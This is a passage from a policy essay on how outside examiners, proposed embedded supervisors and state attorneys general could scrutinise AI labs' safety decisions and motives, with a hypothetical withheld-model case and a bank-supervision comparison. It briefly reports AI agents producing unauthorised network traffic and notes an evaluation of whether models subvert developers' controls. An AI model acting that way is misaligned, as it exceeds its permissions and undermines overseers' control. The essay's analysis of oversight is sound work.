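In Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposed version, the lab completes a decision record before it acts. The record states who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made the decision, and whether anyone can still stop or undo it. The lab adds the outcome later. The supervisor sees the full record, and the public gets a summary stating that the record exists, who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it, and what happened. The summary leaves out challengers' names so that a junior employee can object safely, but it names anyone who overrides a warning.

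The proposal covers earlier decisions as well as releases. Engineers at OpenAI noticed some of their agents' unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but understood its importance only after an audit in July. Records kept only for releases would not include the engineers' reasons for taking no further action in May.

Rosenbacke and colleagues require the person who decides to answer warnings in writing, but they do not otherwise require a statement of reasons, so that person's motives may go unrecorded. A lab could fill this gap by also writing down what would change the decision. If a board records that it will release a model as soon as new safeguards pass a particular test, and then withholds the model after they pass, an examiner can see that something other than the safeguards affected the decision.

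The supervisor's salary would come from a pool that all participating labs pay into and an independent body manages. She would not report to the chief executive, and the lab could not dismiss her. She could block a short, published list of actions, such as starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain level of capability, or letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. Before she blocked an action, the concern would go to a named senior person, then the board, then the independent body, with a deadline at each step.

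If a supervisor with the power to block a release reads the full record and lets the release go ahead, outsiders also learn that she did not find the danger serious enough to block it. When an evaluator without that power raises no public objection, she may have objected in a passage that the lab removed.

No lab has accepted such a supervisor. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that an order to stop would put a company at a disadvantage if it bound only that company, so the supervisor's power to issue one would take effect only after a set number of labs had signed up. A lab could still withdraw from the contract or move its work elsewhere, so they think the arrangement would eventually need a law. They disclose that three of them work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they stand to gain if labs adopt the idea. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed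 legislation that would include embedded evaluators, which would at least make it harder for a lab to remove them.

### What the attorneys general can see

State attorneys general already have powers over OpenAI that no evaluator has. They supervise charities, and a charity controls OpenAI, so they can demand documents that an ordinary citizen or a small shareholder could not get.

The terms of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring gave state attorneys general limited new access. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, announced that her office would receive advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. Most of the continuing access went to the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, who attends OpenAI Group's board meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors. An attorney general who wants to know why the company released a particular model must still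 open an investigation, as California's Rob Bonta did in August 2026.

The restructuring terms are the only arrangement discussed here that makes motive a legal question. The directors promised to disregard stockholders' interests when making safety and security decisions. To enforce that promise, an attorney general would have to find out what the directors considered. She would face the usual difficulty of proving motive, and the company could argue that the decision was not about safety.

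Taxpayers fund these offices and voters can remove Bonta and Jennings, so OpenAI cannot cut the offices' budgets or remove either official. But elected officials may have their own reasons for attacking or sparing a famous company. Their investigations are also mostly confidential until they produce a settlement or a lawsuit. This oversight depends on a charity controlling the company, so Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no equivalent.

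| | Who pays | Who can remove the examiner | What the examiner sees | What the public may read | Risks or motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's own funders | Anthropic, since the access is voluntary | Much of what an employee sees | Conclusions, with evidence redacted | Risks, and whether Anthropic keeps its commitments |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Nobody pays a fee; OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI approves staff and controls access | A handful of models and selected internal tests | A redacted report, with no results on internal-only models | Risks |
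| Supervisor proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues | A pool funded by all participating labs | An independent body | Full decision records | A summary, including who overrode a warning | Risks, and reasons for rejecting warnings |
| Attorneys general at OpenAI | Taxpayers | Voters | Notice of governance changes; more if they investigate | Mostly what appears in a settlement or lawsuit | Both, in safety and security decisions |

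### One withheld model, examined

Suppose a lab announces on 21 March that it is withholding a new model because the model could help hackers. An examiner with full access collects the following records.

| Date | Record | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Capacity forecast | Too few chips to offer the model to everyone before June |
| 5 March | Launch plan | General release moves from April to June |
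| 12 March | Test results | The model breaks into 7 of 10 practice networks |
| 16 March | Objection | A sales manager writes that rivals' models hack almost as well, so waiting protects nobody |
| 17 March | Reply | The head of security answers that the rivals' models broke into only 2 of the 10 |
| 19 March | Board paper and vote | No release until safeguards block such attacks, even if the chips arrive early |

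A week before it had the test results, the lab had already chosen to wait until June, so the results cannot have caused that delay. The board paper shows that the danger still mattered, because the directors added a condition that more chips would not satisfy. By 19 March the lab had two reasons to wait, and either alone would have kept it waiting until June.

The examiner should also ask who ordered the tests and when. If the lab scheduled them in January, as it did for every model, the timing is not suspicious. If an executive requested them on 6 March, the day after the launch slipped, the lab may have gone looking for a danger to cite, as Wilbur Ross's staff went looking for a department to request the census question. She can check the dates against records that are hard to alter afterwards, such as computer logs and correspondence with the chip supplier, and interview the directors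 separately.

She does not have to discover every director's true motive. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators take the safety claims a developer makes and try to verify or falsify them. The same method would suit a claim about reasons. Here the claim is that the lab withheld the model because of the danger, and the public could read a finding like this:

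> Before the company received the test results it cited, it had already postponed general release until June for a reason unrelated to safety. The results were sound. On 19 March the board made release conditional on new safeguards, even if the other reason no longer applied. One manager objected in writing and received a written answer before the vote. The company gave us every record we requested.

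This account contains nothing useful to a hacker, since it doesn't mention chips or networks, and it keeps the sales manager anonymous. Readers can still learn from it that the announcement was true but incomplete, and what to watch for in June. If the safeguards are still failing their tests by then and the lab sells the model anyway, its condition did little to constrain it.

The lab would probably object to the first sentence, because a competitor could guess that the unnamed reason was a shortage of chips. But without that sentence, the finding merely endorses the announcement, so the value of the exercise depends on who controls redactions. Under its terms with Apollo, as Mowshowitz quotes them, OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential information but not of a finding simply because it is unfavourable. A shortage of chips is both confidential and unfavourable, so the lab and the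 examiner could disagree about whether the sentence may be removed. One solution is for the examiner to publish it after a few months, once the capacity forecast is out of date.

### What never reaches the file

An examiner could read all those documents and still be wrong about the reasons. For example, the chief executive might have phoned two directors on the evening of 18 March and told them that a frightening announcement would help the coming share sale. If nobody made a note of the call, the board paper would not show it. The examiner could ask each director about private calls, but they might lie or have forgotten.

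People also rarely write down what everyone in the room already knows, such as the company's need to raise money next year. A director may never have asked herself whether she would have voted for delay if the chips had been available, so the examiner would have no answer to find. And if the directors have persuaded themselves that whatever helps the company also helps the world, their private messages will match their press release, and both will be sincere.

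Some decisions leave no file. A lab that decides not to run a worrying test has no results to explain, and a manager who never asks for a delay has no objection on record. An examiner who starts from announcements will miss these cases, so she would also need to look at a random sample of ordinary releases.

### Capture and access

Examiners can become too friendly with the company they examine. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a rigorous examiner confirms a lab's stated safety reason in 80% of the cases where it was genuine and, by mistake, in 10% of those where it was a pretext. Her confirmation would raise a listener's confidence in the reason from 50% to 89%. If she wants to be invited back and so confirms 40% of the pretexts, her confirmation should raise that confidence only to 67%. The public sees the same report in both cases.

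Outsiders' best protection is an examiner's record of unwelcome findings, and METR's is good so far. Rules about money help too, but they can't remove the problem, because few people can do this work and many of them have worked for a lab or may want to. AI Evaluator Forum recommends that each lab admit several organisations and encourage them to report where they disagree with one another and with the company's employees. A lab would find it harder to win over all of them, and outsiders could see from published disagreements which questions are still open.

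A lab can also defeat an inquiry by limiting what the examiner sees. Apollo Research had planned for a team of six to spend four months at OpenAI, investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. On 4 December, less than three weeks after the pilot was announced, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that the team might be unable to reach a definite finding. OpenAI may have had good security reasons for doing so. The public knows about the dispute because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency".

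Asking several labs for the same records would put more pressure on any lab that refused. If three of four companies hand over a type of record, the fourth will struggle to argue that no responsible company could. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

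Labs can reasonably worry that every examiner is another place from which secrets can leak. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys, which gave access to public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An organisation that holds several labs' secrets will be a more attractive target than it was when it tested only public models.

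### Liability and paperwork

Plaintiffs could use a decision record against a lab, as they could any written objection. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that a review should judge a decision by what people knew when they made it, so a careful record protects someone whose reasonable choice turned out badly. A jury might not follow that rule, though a reviewer could. Rosenbacke and colleagues also acknowledge that people who fear personal blame tend to choose whatever is easiest to defend. An AI lab might then become more cautious, or make a habit of finding an outside consultant to approve each decision.

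A lab that shows the record to an examiner could also lose its attorney-client privilege. Congress solved this problem for banks with a 2006 law that lets a bank give privileged material to its supervisor and keep the privilege against everyone else. No similar federal law protects a lab that opens its files to METR, so its lawyers have a defensible reason to hold back the most candid documents about a decision. Extending the banking rule to approved AI examiners would remove that reason, with little downside for anyone.

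Labs might also comply only on paper. A manager can make a decision first, then ask a colleague for an objection that is easy to answer and file a record that looks complete. Rosenbacke and colleagues would make this harder by having labs publish numbers, especially how many decisions changed after a challenge. They consider this more revealing than how often a supervisor stopped something, since frequent stops could mean either a vigilant supervisor or a careless lab. But a lab could inflate the number of changed decisions by proposing things it never meant to do and withdrawing them when challenged. An examiner would have to pick some decisions herself and compare each record with the messages staff sent at the time.

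### The warning from Credit Suisse

Both Amodei and his critics cite bank supervision as the model. Bank supervisors have the powers that AI evaluators lack. They can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and can ultimately restrict or close a bank. The law usually requires them to keep most of this confidential. American banks, for example, may not disclose the ratings their supervisors give them.

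This arrangement can go wrong, as it did with Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank. FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, later reported that it had carried out 108 on-site reviews there between 2018 and 2022 and found 382 points that required action, 113 of them high or critical risks. Until then, outsiders had read about some of FINMA's enforcement cases but had not seen those totals. On 15 March 2023, FINMA and the Swiss central bank announced that Credit Suisse met the capital and liquidity requirements for important banks. Four days later, the government announced that rival bank UBS would take over Credit Suisse in an emergency deal.

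The announcement of 15 March was a short conclusion from an examiner who had seen the files, and the public would get the same from an examiner of AI labs. The announcement was apparently accurate, but it covered less than depositors wanted to know. A finding that a lab "followed its safety framework" could mislead in the same way if the framework is weak.

FINMA also had strong powers that it hesitated to use. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that a supervisor should record her decisions not to act, and that somebody should review them. FINMA later asked for the power to impose fines and for a system that assigns responsibilities to named senior managers, which is similar to naming an owner in a decision record.

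Bank supervisors have an unusually good reason for secrecy. If they publish a warning, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and cause the collapse the supervisors feared. An AI lab has no depositors, so a critical finding might lower its share price or send customers to a rival, but it would not usually destroy the company over a weekend. An AI supervisor could therefore publish warnings much sooner than FINMA did.
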